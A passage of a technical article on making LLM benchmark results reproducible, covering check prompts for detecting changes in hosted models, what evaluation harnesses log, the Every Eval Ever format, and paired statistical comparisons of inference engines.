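The best check prompts are ones that split the model's answers. If it answers "B" 60 per cent of the time and "C" 40 per cent, a small change in its probabilities will shift those shares, whereas the same change may have no visible effect on a prompt it always answers with "B".

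For prompts with short answers, a simple measure of change is

*d* = ½ Σ |*p*(*a*) − *q*(*a*)|,

where *p*(*a*) and *q*(*a*) are the shares of answer *a* in two periods. The measure is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the two periods have no answers in common. Suppose the model answers "B" 41 times out of 50 before the run and 29 times afterwards, and "C" otherwise. The shares of "B" are 0.82 and 0.58, so *d* is 0.24.

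Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large on about one prompt in 60, so more than a quarter of 20-prompt checks on an unchanged service would show at least one. A single test on the sum of *d* over all the prompts is therefore better. The evaluator shuffles the "before" and "after" labels among each prompt's answers several thousand times and counts how often the shuffled total is at least as large as the real one. If that happens in fewer than 5 per cent of shuffles, the service has probably changed.

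If a service returns log probabilities, comparing them is more sensitive than comparing answers, because a shift can show up in them before it changes any answer. Longer free-text answers rarely repeat exactly, so they need a test that measures how similar texts are, such as the one Gao and colleagues used.

This procedure has a good chance of catching a replaced model, an ignored reasoning setting, a new output limit or severe quantization, provided the change happens between two checks. It is much less likely to catch faults that affect few requests. A fault in 1 per cent of requests can move an answer's share by at most one percentage point, which is smaller than the sampling noise in 1,000 answers. A fault in 16 per cent of requests, as in Anthropic's worst hour, could shift the share enough to detect. But with sticky routing, an evaluator's requests might all reach healthy servers or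 all reach faulty ones, and if they reached faulty ones in every check, the checks would agree with each other despite the fault.

The checks also miss problems that affect only other kinds of input. Text prompts, for example, would not have revealed the image bug in GPT-6 Sol. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline that users were reporting in 2025, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A host could also deceive evaluators by recognising repeated prompts and treating them differently.

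An evaluator can't detect a fault that predates the first check without a separate reference, such as a self-hosted copy of an open-weight model that answers the same prompts. Outsiders usually have no such reference for a closed model, so they can detect only whether the service changed. If the checks reveal a change, the evaluator should publish the results from each period separately and rerun the affected questions.

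Pape and colleagues recommend describing results as time-dependent when the evaluator can't fix the route or the model revision. In a paper, this can take a few sentences. The host, dates and numbers in this example are invented:

> We tested gpt-oss-120b at high reasoning effort through OpenRouter on 12 November 2026, from 09:10 to 15:40 UTC. We allowed only one host, Example Cloud, which declares MXFP4 weights, and turned fallbacks off. The host does not disclose its engine, chips or batch sizes, and it returned no system fingerprint. We retried 14 of 3,000 requests after errors, and 9 answers reached the output limit. We sent 20 check prompts 50 times each before, during and after the run and detected no change. When we repeated the benchmark on 26 November, the score was 0.8 points lower. Our results apply to this host on these dates. We publish the raw responses with their timestamps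 and request IDs.

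## What evaluation tools log automatically

Recording all these settings by hand is slow, and evaluators can easily forget one. Most evaluators already use an evaluation harness, a program that sends test questions to a model, scores the answers and writes a log. If harnesses also logged the serving configuration, evaluators could publish it with almost no extra work. The logs contain detailed records of the questions, prompts, sampling settings and scores, but much less about the engine and chips, because the harness usually can't access that information.

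### Three harnesses compared

EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness (lm-eval) writes a results file for each run, and a second file with the individual answers if the user turns on sample logging. The results file records, as one string, the options the user passed to load the model, such as "dtype=bfloat16". When lm-eval loads the model itself through Hugging Face transformers, it also logs the number format, revision hash and batch size. The file includes PyTorch's description of the local machine too, which lists the GPU and driver.

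Stanford University's HELM splits its log into several files, as Batzner and colleagues describe. One contains the run's specification, including the "deployment", meaning how HELM accesses the model, such as through a hosting company's API. Another contains the prompt, answer and time for every request.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) develops a third harness, Inspect, which it describes as built to make evaluations reproducible and comparable across providers. UK AISI's log format reference, *inspect_ai.log*, lists fields for the model name, the user's model arguments, package versions and the Git commit of the evaluation code, with a flag for uncommitted changes. It lists no named field for the chips, the precision or the server's batching.

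In the table, "none described" means that Batzner and colleagues mention no such field in HELM's files.

| Information | lm-eval | Inspect | HELM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model name | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Route to the model | Type of interface | Provider, and the server address if the user sets one | Deployment, if the user sets one |
| Engine version | For transformers | If the user adds it | None described |
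| Precision | If the user passed it, or if transformers runs the model | If the user passed it | None described |
| Chips and driver | For the machine running the harness | If the user adds them | None described |
| Limit on parallel requests | If the user passed it | Yes, with later changes | None described |
| Server's batching | Batch size, if transformers runs the model | No field | None described |
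| Time | Date of the run | Start and end of the run and of each question | Time of each request |
| Individual answers | If the user turns on sample logging | Yes, unless the user turns them off | Yes |

Inspect's limit on parallel requests helps a reader work out the largest possible batch. The limit can change during a run if the user has turned on an adaptive mode or someone adjusts it by hand, so a reader who looked only at the starting value could get the wrong number. The log lists adaptive and manual changes separately, and the function effective_generate_config applies the manual changes to the starting value.

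By default, Inspect saves the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and for errors. An evaluator who wants every raw response, for example to count system fingerprints, needs to set `log_model_api` to true. The default log is more helpful for agent tests. It records each attempt's total time, errors and retries, any switch to a fallback model, and any limit that ended the attempt, so an evaluator can count timeouts after the run.

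### Why the harness lacks the server's settings

Most engines and hosting companies accept requests in the same web format, which OpenAI introduced for its own API. The harness sends a model name, a prompt and sampling settings to a web address and gets back text, token counts and a reason for stopping. This lets one harness test a model on vLLM, on SGLang or at a hosting company with hardly any changes, but neither the request nor the response includes the precision, chips or batching used.

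Suppose an evaluator runs GSM8K on Qwen3-8B, served by vLLM in BF16, then restarts the server with an option that converts the weights to FP8 and runs the test again. Both logs will contain the same address and model name. Apart from the times, only the answers and scores can differ.

Some log fields are easy to mistake for descriptions of the inference server. If the harness runs on a laptop and the model runs on a rented H100, lm-eval's machine description will list the laptop's hardware. Inspect's package versions are those of the evaluation software, so they can't show whether a separate server ran vLLM 0.19.0 or 0.19.1. Inspect's "batch" option is for the batch-processing APIs that some providers sell at a discount, not for how a server groups requests on its chips.

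### Getting the settings into the log

The simplest solution is to start the engine from the harness. lm-eval can load a model through vLLM, and Inspect can start a local vLLM server. The user then passes the engine's options to the harness, which logs them, and any description of the local machine also covers the hardware running the model. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai*, Inspect accepts model arguments from a JSON or YAML file, so an evaluator can publish the same file that configured the run.

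This still records only what the user requested, which may differ from what the engine used. Harness developers could fix this by copying the engine's resolved configuration into the log after startup.

When evaluators can't start the engine themselves, for example because several colleagues share a server, the harness could request the server's settings before it sends the first question. vLLM and SGLang servers can both return their version number, and SGLang servers can also return their launch settings. If several copies of the model share one address, the reply describes only the copy that received the request. The harness should repeat the request at the end, since someone may have restarted the server with different options during the run. Commercial hosts generally don't offer this information.

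An evaluator using any engine can also attach the server's own files to the log. Inspect allows this even after a run has finished, and stores the author, time and reason for each change. The code below uses invented file names and adds a run record to a finished log.

```python
import json
from datetime import datetime, timezone
from inspect_ai.log import (
    MetadataEdit, ProvenanceData, edit_eval_log,
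    read_eval_log, write_eval_log,
)

path = "logs/gsm8k-qwen3-8b.eval"
log = read_eval_log(path, header_only=True)

with open("serving_record.json") as f:
    serving = json.load(f)

log = edit_eval_log(
    log,
    edits=[MetadataEdit(metadata_set={"serving": serving})],
    provenance=ProvenanceData(
        timestamp=datetime.now(timezone.utc),
        author="A. Evaluator",
        reason="Attach the server's resolved configuration",
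    ),
)
write_eval_log(log, path, header_only=True)
```

It is easy to attach the wrong server startup log, especially after several restarts. Comparing times catches many of these mistakes. The log should begin before the evaluation does, and the server should not have restarted between then and the end of the evaluation.

### Every Eval Ever

Even complete logs are hard to compare when each harness has its own format. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes how differing reporting formats and runtime settings make models harder to compare. Batzner and colleagues developed Every Eval Ever, a shared format with a public database of results, and IBM is one of its many participants. About 40 researchers gave structured feedback on the design, and about 110 more commented informally.

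Each record is a JSON file about one run of one model. It has five blocks:

- **Source.** This block gives the organisation that supplied the result and its relationship to the model's developer. It also distinguishes results from an actual run from those that someone copied from a paper or leaderboard.
- **Model.** This contains the model's name and developer, and how the evaluator accessed it.
- **Generation settings.** These include the temperature, the output limit and any stop sequences.
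- **Results.** Each score comes with an explanation of the metric, such as whether lower is better, and may include a margin of error.
- **Individual answers.** An optional companion file contains each prompt, answer and score, and for agents the tool calls.

An explanation of how a metric was computed can keep readers from wrongly blaming the engine for a difference in scores. Batzner and colleagues give two scores for Llama-2-7B on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. One script produced 5.47 and another, which used vLLM, produced 8.79. Both scripts computed the same total, but one divided it by the number of tokens and the other by the number of words.

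The model block has two fields for the serving configuration. For a hosted model, "inference_platform" names the service, such as OpenAI or OpenRouter. For a local run, "inference_engine" gives the engine's name and version. Both are optional. Batzner and colleagues describe no named field for chips, number formats or batching, but contributors can add these under "additional_details", which accepts any entry. This example uses the invented Qwen3-8B run from the worked record above:

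```json
"model_info": {
  "name": "Qwen3-8B",
  "id": "Qwen/Qwen3-8B",
  "developer": "Qwen",
  "inference_engine": {"name": "vllm", "version": "0.26.0"},
  "additional_details": {
    "weights_format": "bfloat16",
    "kv_cache_format": "bfloat16",
    "gpu": "NVIDIA H100 SXM 80GB",
    "gpu_count": "1",
    "max_sequences": "64",
    "harness_parallel_requests": "32",
    "run_record_sha256": "4c19ae..."
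  }
}
```

A free-form field preserves the information but makes it hard to search. One contributor may write "precision: bf16" and another "dtype: bfloat16", and a program would have to treat the two as equivalent. Batzner and colleagues gave a setting its own field only if at least one existing tool or publication reported it, most contributors considered it necessary for interpreting or reusing the score, and others were likely to have it available in future. A setting that few evaluators can see may fail the last condition, and without a standard name it will probably remain rarely reported.

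Converters create records automatically from lm-eval, Inspect and HELM logs, and volunteers have written more converters for public leaderboards. The converters sometimes have to guess how the evaluator ran the model. The HELM converter looks up the deployment in HELM's registry, and if that fails, it guesses the platform. The lm-eval converter infers the engine from the type of interface, and the user can supply the engine's name and version.

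The Inspect converter derives the platform from the model's path. It can also use the responses to make the model name more exact. For instance, it may change the requested name "openai/azure/gpt-4o-mini" to "openai/gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18", which identifies a dated version.

### Accepting incomplete records

A valid record must name the harness, because the choice of harness can affect the score. LLaMA 65B, for example, scored 63.7 on MMLU with HELM and 48.8 with lm-eval. But the record doesn't have to include the engine, the platform or the date of the run. The only date it must include is its own creation date. This is a serious weakness for hosted models, because nobody can tell whether an undated Claude Sonnet 4 score comes from the weeks in 2025 when Anthropic's servers had faults.

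Batzner and colleagues accept incomplete records because a stricter format would exclude many existing results. They conservatively estimate that rerunning everything in the database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. But a contributor who knows the engine can leave it out and still pass the automatic checks. The database could require the serving fields only for new runs, which the source block already separates from copied results.

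The database also keeps apparent duplicates, because each run has its own random identifier and the validator warns about duplicates without rejecting them. Two runs that differ only in an unrecorded engine setting therefore both stay in the database, where a researcher can notice any difference in their scores. Contributors can't edit an accepted record, so anyone who later learns which engine was used has to submit a new record to replace it.

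### How often the platform is missing

In May 2026, the database held about 230,000 results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks. The inference platform was missing or marked as unknown in 98 per cent of the rows. Only about 2,400 rows listed a platform, and 849 of those listed Ollama, which is an engine rather than a hosting company. "Google" and "Gemini" appeared as separate platforms. Another 30 rows listed only the router, OpenRouter.

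The results came from 31 formats. When each format counts equally, the platform field is filled in for 27 per cent of rows. The share across all rows is much lower because a few sources supply most of the database. alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers, supplied 71 per cent of the runs, and Hugging Face supplied another 12 per cent.

The two averages can differ. If one source has 900 rows that name no platform and another has 100 rows that all name one, 10 per cent of the rows name a platform, but the average of the two sources is 50 per cent. The 27 per cent figure suggests that some of the smaller sources report the platform well. It doesn't mean that a result picked at random has a 27 per cent chance of naming the platform.

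This table shows how often other fields are filled in, again with each format counted equally.

| Field | Average fill rate |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Link to the benchmark's source | 96% |
| Metric identifier | 77% |
| Number of samples behind the margin of error | 30% |
| Inference platform | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Maximum output length | 23% |
| Number of model parameters | 3% |

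Temperature is missing slightly more often than the platform, even though the evaluator normally chooses the temperature. Lack of access therefore can't be the only reason fields are empty.

The 98 per cent figure probably overstates how often evaluators failed to report the platform. A local run should name an engine instead of a platform, and Batzner and colleagues give no fill rate for the engine field. An importer may also have copied a paper's table of scores but not the paragraph describing the setup.

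### Rerunning HELM

Batzner and colleagues also tested whether they could reproduce published HELM results question by question. They reran three older models, Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B v1.3 and Falcon-7B, on 14 benchmarks and converted both sets of logs to the shared format. They matched the questions using a hash of the prompt and the correct answer, then counted how often the official and local scores were equal. This worked for 39 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark.

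The three failures came from Entity-Matching, a benchmark based on product listings. Each run had 1,000 questions, with the same ID numbers in both runs, but no question appeared in both. A newer version of pandas, a data-handling library, had put the rows in a different order, so the same random seed selected different products. The researchers confirmed this by rebuilding both software environments. Anyone who matched the results by ID number would have compared answers to different questions and could easily have blamed the engine for the difference.

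Among the combinations that matched, the largest difference was for Pythia on a synthetic reasoning test. The official answers were empty and scored zero, while the local answers contained text and some earned points. HELM's lower-level files showed that the model had also produced text in the official run. Each answer began with a line break, which was also the stop signal, so the software cut off everything after it.

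Both runs requested greedy decoding but used different software to run the model. Nobody specified a deployment for the official run, so HELM sent the requests to the hosting company Together AI. The local run used Hugging Face transformers. The researchers could see the empty answers in the converted records, but they had to check HELM's own files and source code to identify the host.

On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, the official and local scores were equal about 92 per cent of the time for all three models. WikiFact uses a temperature of 1, so two runs can differ even on the same server. If a question has probability *p* of being marked correct in each run, the two scores agree with probability

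*p*² + (1 − *p*)²,

because both must be right or both wrong. At *p* = 0.04, for example, this is 92.3 per cent. If *p* varies between questions, the average agreement is higher by twice the variance of *p*. The formula is only approximate here, since the official log kept one answer per question and the local log kept five. Random sampling can still explain most or all of the disagreement, so it isn't evidence of a serving problem.

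Several smaller differences remained, mostly with Pythia. Some answers had changed even though the questions matched and the decoding was not random. Batzner and colleagues suspect the serving software but could not confirm it, because without a record of the original setup they could not separate the effects of the model file, quantization, precision, tokenizer and kernels. If the official logs had included these settings, the researchers could have changed them one at a time until they reproduced the original answers.

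### Joint work by UK AISI and EvalEval, and results on Hugging Face

UK AISI is now working with the EvalEval coalition, the research group behind Every Eval Ever. *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible* (Ghosh, 2026) presented the collaboration on 22 September. The Inspect converter can already turn UK AISI's detailed logs into shared records. If both formats had standard fields for precision, chips and batching, the converter could carry these settings across without guesswork.

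Hugging Face's Community Evals feature displays scores for selected benchmarks on the Hub, the company's website. *Evaluating agents on the Hub* (Rogge, 2026) describes testing six open models on one of these benchmarks, Google's Physical-Engineering's Last Exam. Everything from the sandboxes to the storage of the agents' traces ran on Hugging Face's infrastructure, so evaluators don't have to keep their own machine running for a day. A company that both runs the evaluation and publishes the score could also copy the engine version, chip and precision from the job to the results page, so evaluators wouldn't have to enter them by hand.

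## How to measure and state the remaining uncertainty

A second evaluator often can't match the original setup, even with a complete run record, because the same chips may be unavailable or a host may have changed its servers. The evaluator can still measure how much the score depends on the setup, and a reader can put rough bounds on a published score without running anything.

Metrology, the science of measurement, distinguishes repeatability from reproducibility. According to AgroParisTech's *Repeatability/Reproducibility*, a repeatability condition keeps the procedure, operators, measuring system and location the same over a short period, while a reproducibility condition changes the location and operators. An evaluator who runs a benchmark twelve times on one server has therefore measured only repeatability. JCGM, the committee behind the international vocabulary of metrology, adds that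 a specification should state, as far as practical, which conditions changed and which did not.

### Questions, runs and configurations

Three things can change a score when the model stays the same:

- **The choice of questions.** GPQA Diamond's 198 questions are a sample of the science questions its writers could have asked. Another 198 would give a different score.
- **Repeated runs.** The same setup can answer the same question differently on a second attempt.
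- **The configuration.** Another engine, chip or number format can raise or lower the average.

If the three are independent, their variances add up:

Var(score) = *σ*²(questions)/*N* + *σ*²(runs)/(*N* × *R*) + *σ*²(configuration),

where *N* is the number of questions and *R* the number of times the model answers each one. The first two terms follow Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, who calls them data noise and prediction noise. *R* appears only in the second term, so repeated runs can't reduce the other two. To reduce the third, the evaluator has to test several configurations and average the results.

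The table shows this for a test with 198 questions, with all figures given as standard deviations in points. The configuration figure of 1.7 comes from Qwen3 4B's GPQA scores across six engines. The other inputs are invented.

| Runs per question | From questions | From runs | From configuration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| 16 | 2.9 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
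| 64 | 2.9 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 3.4 |

Repeated runs under one configuration can show none of the variation between configurations. When Pape and colleagues ran Qwen3 4B on GPQA twelve times per engine with greedy decoding, five of the six engines each gave the same score in all twelve runs, but those scores ranged from 34.85 to 38.89 per cent between engines.

Adding questions doesn't reduce the third term either, and it makes an interval that ignores the configuration more misleading. With the figures above, a 95 per cent interval based only on questions and runs would contain the average across configurations about 92 per cent of the time with 198 questions, 71 per cent with 1,980 and 30 per cent with 19,800. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found the same pattern when evaluators ignore the choice of judge model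 and prompt wording. He recommends averaging over such choices or reporting next to the score how much it depends on them.

With greedy decoding, a rounding difference can flip the same questions on every run, so it counts as a configuration effect. When the model samples its answers, some of this effect becomes random variation between runs, which averaging reduces. Yuan and colleagues caution that averages of several sampled runs can still vary significantly between hardware setups. They recommend either reporting several sampled runs with error bars, with more runs for 16-bit formats and small tests, or using FP32 for a single greedy run.

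Whether to count the first term depends on what the score is for. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, measured on the test's own questions, from generalized accuracy, which covers the wider population of similar questions. The first term drops out if a second evaluator reruns the same questions, because the choice of questions can't explain a different score. It stays if the reader wants to know how well the model answers questions of that kind.

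### Comparing two engines question by question

Evaluators often run a full test on a fast engine because the reference implementation is too slow. Pape and colleagues suggest that benchmark platforms run both where feasible and report the score difference. A subset of the questions is often enough:

1. Choose the reference engine and the smallest difference that would matter before seeing any scores.
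2. Draw the questions at random, or use the whole test if it is short.
3. Give both engines the same prompt tokens, penalties and output limit.
4. Run both on the same questions, and run one of them a second time.
5. Save the answer and score for every question.
6. Count the questions that only the fast engine got right (*g*, for gained) and those that only the reference got right (*l*, for lost).

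With *n* questions, the score difference is *d* = (*g* − *l*)/*n*, and its standard error is

SE = √(*g* + *l* − (*g* − *l*)²/*n*) / *n*.

The 95 per cent paired interval is approximately *d* ± 1.96 × SE. Questions that both engines got right, or both got wrong, add nothing to the difference.

This calculation follows Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), who warn in *When LLMs get significantly worse* against treating the two scores as independent, since both engines answered the same questions. If each engine gets about half the questions right and their results differ on 10 per cent of them, assuming independence makes the standard error 2.2 times too large and can hide a real drop in accuracy.

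When few results change, the exact McNemar test is safer than the formula. If neither engine is better, each changed question is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, so the test calculates how often fair coin tosses would give a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

With several runs per engine, the evaluator should first average each question's scores on each engine, then subtract one engine's average from the other's. The standard error is the standard deviation of these differences divided by √*n*, where *n* is the number of questions. Counting five answers to one question as five questions would make the interval too narrow. According to *evalci* (2026), a Python library for such comparisons, standard errors that account for this grouping can be more than three times the naive ones. Kübler and colleagues provide a script for lm-eval, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller,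 2024) gives formulas for paired and unpaired comparisons.

Averaging many runs can help a lot on short tests. Wang estimates that two models scoring about 50 per cent on HumanEval's 164 problems must differ by 11 points to be distinguishable at the usual 5 per cent significance level if the evaluator ignores that both models answered the same problems. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers the required difference to 8 points, and averaging many runs as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

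### What the disagreement rate adds

The disagreement rate is the share of questions on which the two runs differ. Pape and colleagues count every changed final answer, including one wrong answer replacing another. Kübler and colleagues count only changes between right and wrong, so their rate is (*g* + *l*)/*n*. Evaluators should state which definition they use.

Kübler and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on 25,282 questions. Their baseline was vLLM in BF16 on eight H100 GPUs, and each row changes one thing from that baseline.

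| Change from the baseline | Results that changed | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None (same command again) | 1.31% | +0.02 |
| Engine: transformers | 2.76% | +0.08 |
| One GPU instead of eight | 2.40% | +0.01 |
| A100 GPUs | 2.73% | +0.14 |
| FP8 model | 8.71% | +0.04 |
| FP8 KV cache | 9.03% | −0.79 |

In the first row, switching to transformers changed 2.76 per cent of the results, but repeating the command on the same engine changed nearly half as many, so it is worth running one engine twice. The last two rows have almost the same disagreement rate, yet only the FP8 cache significantly lowered the score. A high rate therefore shows that individual results depend on the setup, and it widens the interval, but it doesn't prove that an engine is worse.

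A reference engine can also expose bugs. A 4-bit version of Llama 3.3 70B scored 17.70 per cent on vLLM, while the original scored 57.15 per cent. Kübler and colleagues spot-checked the 4-bit version on transformers and found a much smaller drop, which pointed to a bug in vLLM. Someone with only the vLLM result could easily have blamed quantization.

The expected disagreement rate also determines how many questions to run. When the score difference is small, the margin is roughly 1.96 × √(*f*/*n*), where *f* is the disagreement rate and *n* is the number of questions. With 1,000 questions, the margin is 1.1 points at a rate of 3 per cent and 2.4 points at 15 per cent.

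Kübler and colleagues suggest saving time by dropping questions whose results rarely change. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro ten times with some sampling, and 5,604 of the 12,032 questions never changed between right and wrong. Removing such questions makes a loss in score faster to detect, but it also makes the loss look larger. If an evaluator keeps half the questions and finds a two-point loss, the loss on the full test is about one point, assuming that no dropped question would have changed.

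### A worked example on GPQA Diamond

In the engine comparison by Pape and colleagues, Qwen3 4B correctly answered 71 of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions (35.86 per cent) on transformers and 77 (38.89 per cent) on llama.cpp, a net gain of six questions, or 3.03 percentage points.

The two scores alone don't show how many individual results changed. If llama.cpp gained 18 questions and lost 12, the standard error is √(30 − 36/198)/198, or about 2.8 points, and the 95 per cent interval runs from −2.4 to 8.4 points. Other splits with the same net gain give quite different intervals, and all three splits in the table are assumed.

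| Gained | Lost | Disagreement rate | Standard error | 95% interval | Exact *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 3.0% | 1.2 | 0.6 to 5.4 | 0.03 |
| 18 | 12 | 15.2% | 2.8 | −2.4 to 8.4 | 0.36 |
| 30 | 24 | 27.3% | 3.7 | −4.2 to 10.3 | 0.50 |

A reader who has the scores for each question can tell which row applies. Pape and colleagues recommend publishing them for this reason.

The 2.8 points is easy to confuse with two other figures. The first is the standard error of a single score, which is about 3.4 points for a score of 35.86 per cent on 198 questions. It describes how much the transformers score might change with a different set of questions. The second is the 4.9 points obtained for the difference by combining the standard errors of both scores as if they were independent, which is too large because it ignores the pairing.

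The other is the standard deviation between repeated runs. Qwen3 Thinking 30B averaged 69.28 per cent on vLLM, with a standard deviation of 2.56 points across twelve greedy runs. Two single runs on that setup would typically differ by about 3.6 points, so a six-question gap between them would not be unusual. Qwen3 4B scored the same in all twelve runs on transformers and in all twelve on llama.cpp, so repeating that experiment exactly should reproduce the six-question gap.

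A gap on these 198 questions can be repeatable even though its interval includes zero, because the interval reflects uncertainty about whether llama.cpp would also score higher on similar questions. In the middle row, the evidence is too weak to tell.

The interval accounts for uncertainty from the choice of questions and, for engines whose answers vary, some of the variation between runs. It doesn't account for how the result might change with a third engine, a newer version of llama.cpp, another chip or another model. It also doesn't account for mistakes that affect both runs, such as a faulty scoring rule.

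An interval that includes zero does not show that two engines are equivalent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) sets a limit on the acceptable difference in advance and declares two setups equivalent only if the whole 90 per cent interval lies within that limit. In the GPQA example, that interval runs from −1.5 to 7.6 points. It includes zero, so the data do not show a difference between the engines, but it also extends above two points, so the engines would fail an equivalence test with a limit of two points in either direction.

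GPQA has too few questions to support a stricter limit. Showing equivalence to within one point would take about 4,100 questions at a disagreement rate of 15 per cent, even if the two scores were identical.

Kaplan also includes comparisons where the true difference must be zero. In one, a judge model rated two ordinary runs of the same model on 220 prompts. The average ratings differed by 0.05 on a seven-point scale, and the 95 per cent interval included zero. Another used a form of speculative decoding that in theory leaves the distribution of answers unchanged. During development, this comparison revealed two defects in the experiment that would otherwise have looked like losses of quality.

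### Widening an interval for other configurations

A paired comparison covers two configurations. If a reader wants to predict the score on a third, or doesn't know which configuration produced the published score, the interval needs to include the spread across configurations (the highest score minus the lowest).

If the configuration is unknown, the reader should add the whole spread to both sides:

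score ± (*m* + *S*),

where *m* is the usual margin and *S* is the spread measured on the most similar model and test available. The whole spread belongs on each side because the unknown configuration could be the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring one. If the configuration is known and part of the comparison, the lower end moves down only by the distance to the lowest score and the upper end moves up only by the distance to the highest.

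Qwen3 4B's GPQA scores on the six engines ranged from 34.81 to 38.89 per cent, a spread of 4.08 points. For the transformers score of 35.86, this gives:

| What the reader wants to predict | Engine known to be transformers | Engine unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the same questions, another engine | 34.8 to 38.9 | 31.8 to 39.9 |
| Score on similar questions, another engine | 28.1 to 45.6 | 25.1 to 46.6 |

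The first row uses no margin for repeated runs because the transformers score never varied. The second uses the usual 6.7-point margin for a test with 198 questions.

Adding the spread across engines directly gives a wider interval than adding variances. Adding variances assumes engines are drawn at random, but evaluators choose them, and a given engine can shift the score in the same direction every time. Direct addition is also easier to defend when only a few engines have been compared.

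The rule gives a rough bound, since an untested engine could fall outside the measured range, which is especially likely when only two engines were tested. On a short test, some of the spread between engines comes from chance, so the widened interval is somewhat too wide.

Good disclosure can make the uncertainty interval much narrower. Hidden defaults accounted for nearly all of the 16.60-point spread between engines for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on GSM8K. If a report states the prompt tokens and penalties, readers can use the spread between engines with matching settings; otherwise, they have to allow for the larger spread.

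### Leaderboards, safety limits and large gains

How much this uncertainty matters depends on the claim, and a small lead on a leaderboard is the easiest to overturn. On transformers, Qwen3 4B led the DeepSeek model on GPQA by 2.53 points. If a leaderboard had taken the two scores from unnamed engines, a reader would need to allow for both models' spreads, 4.08 and 8.59 points, which together are five times the lead. Running both models on one named engine and comparing them question by question removes most of this uncertainty, but the result applies only to that engine. On LMDeploy, the DeepSeek model led.

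For a safety limit, only errors that understate the risk matter. Suppose a policy requires fewer than 50 per cent of jailbreak attempts to succeed, and an evaluator measures 45 per cent with a margin of 2 points. The success rate for the DeepSeek model varied by 8.9 points between engines. Adding that spread raises the upper bound from 47 to 55.9 per cent, so the evaluator can't claim that the model meets the limit on every engine.

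The best solution is to test the configuration the developer will deploy. For an open-weight model, anyone can choose the engine, so the highest success rate across common engines is more informative than the average.

Large gains can remain under almost any choice of engine. Across engines, Qwen3 4B scored at most 38.89 per cent on GPQA and Qwen3 Thinking 30B scored at least 69.28 per cent, a gap of at least 30 points. For a gain that large, the output limit and scoring rule are a greater concern than the engine.

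### Identical outputs or an interval

Some evaluators need repeated runs to give identical outputs. If a setup always produces the same tokens, any difference after a software update must come from the update, and one run on a few prompts may be enough to find it. Otherwise, some results change even when nothing is wrong, so a developer needs a statistical test to tell a bug from noise. An evaluator who promises identical outputs should disclose the full run record, including the deterministic mode, container digest and exact chip, along with hashes of the outputs.

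Identical outputs are neither necessary nor sufficient to support a claim about average performance. Kaplan ran the same model with greedy decoding on two machines, and the texts diverged after a few hundred tokens, but that alone doesn't mean either machine gave worse answers. Conversely, five engines each gave Qwen3 4B the same GPQA score on every run, but the scores differed between engines.

An evaluator who relies on an interval can disclose less about the software environment but must disclose more about the results. Readers need the main serving settings, the number of questions and runs, the scores for each question, and the configurations behind any spread. This example uses invented numbers:

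> We ran all 5,000 questions on vLLM and a random 1,000 of them on transformers, with identical prompt tokens and penalties. On those 1,000 questions, vLLM scored 0.6 points lower than transformers (95 per cent paired interval −1.8 to 0.6). Answers to 16 questions were correct only on vLLM and answers to 22 were correct only on transformers, a disagreement rate of 3.8 per cent. Two vLLM runs disagreed on 1.5 per cent. Scores on the 1,000 questions had a spread of 1.4 points across four engines. The paired interval accounts for uncertainty from the choice of questions, but not from the use of other engines or chips. We publish the scores for each question.

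## What existing checklists ask for, and the objections to asking

An interval that covers several engines helps a reader only if the report lists them, and evaluators tend to report what a form asks for. Researchers, an industry consortium and several governments have written checklists, card formats and guides for reporting tests of AI models. Most cover prompts and metrics, but few have a separate entry for the engine, hardware, precision or batching. MLPerf Inference comes closest to covering all four, but it is a speed benchmark.

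### The NeurIPS checklist and MLPerf Inference

*Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau et al., 2021) describes the reproducibility checklist that NeurIPS introduced in 2019. The checklist asked authors to describe their computing infrastructure and list the software their code depends on. Most authors at the time trained their own models, so the main worries were missing code, missing training settings and too few training runs.

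The conference's 2025 checklist asks for the processor type, memory and running time of each experiment, so that readers can tell how much computing they would need. An author can answer fully with "eight H100s, 40 hours" without naming the engine or the number format. The checklist also asks authors who release code to give the exact command and environment, which would usually reveal both.

In another item, authors state which sources of variation their error bars capture. An author who repeated a test on one server could accurately write "variation between runs", and a careful reader would know that the error bars leave out differences between engines.

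MLCommons, an industry consortium, asks for much more in its MLPerf Inference benchmark. Each company that submits a speed result must include a system description listing the model and number of its accelerator chips, the host processor, the memory and the software. A separate file gives the number formats of the weights and inputs. Companies choose their own batch sizes, but the test scenario controls how requests arrive. They arrive all at once in the offline scenario and at random times in the server scenario, where the system has to answer within a time limit. The published code shows how the company batched the requests.

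MLPerf also limits how much accuracy a company can give up for speed. In the division where everyone runs the same model, a submission must typically reach 99 or 99.9 per cent of a reference accuracy. If the reference score is 80 per cent, the 99 per cent rule requires a score of at least 79.2 per cent. A company can use FP8 as long as its score meets that minimum.

Hardware companies accept these rules because they want to advertise their machines, and readers can't interpret a speed result without knowing which machine produced it. People who test accuracy or safety have usually treated the score as a property of the model alone, so they developed their forms without such entries.

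### Card formats for evaluations

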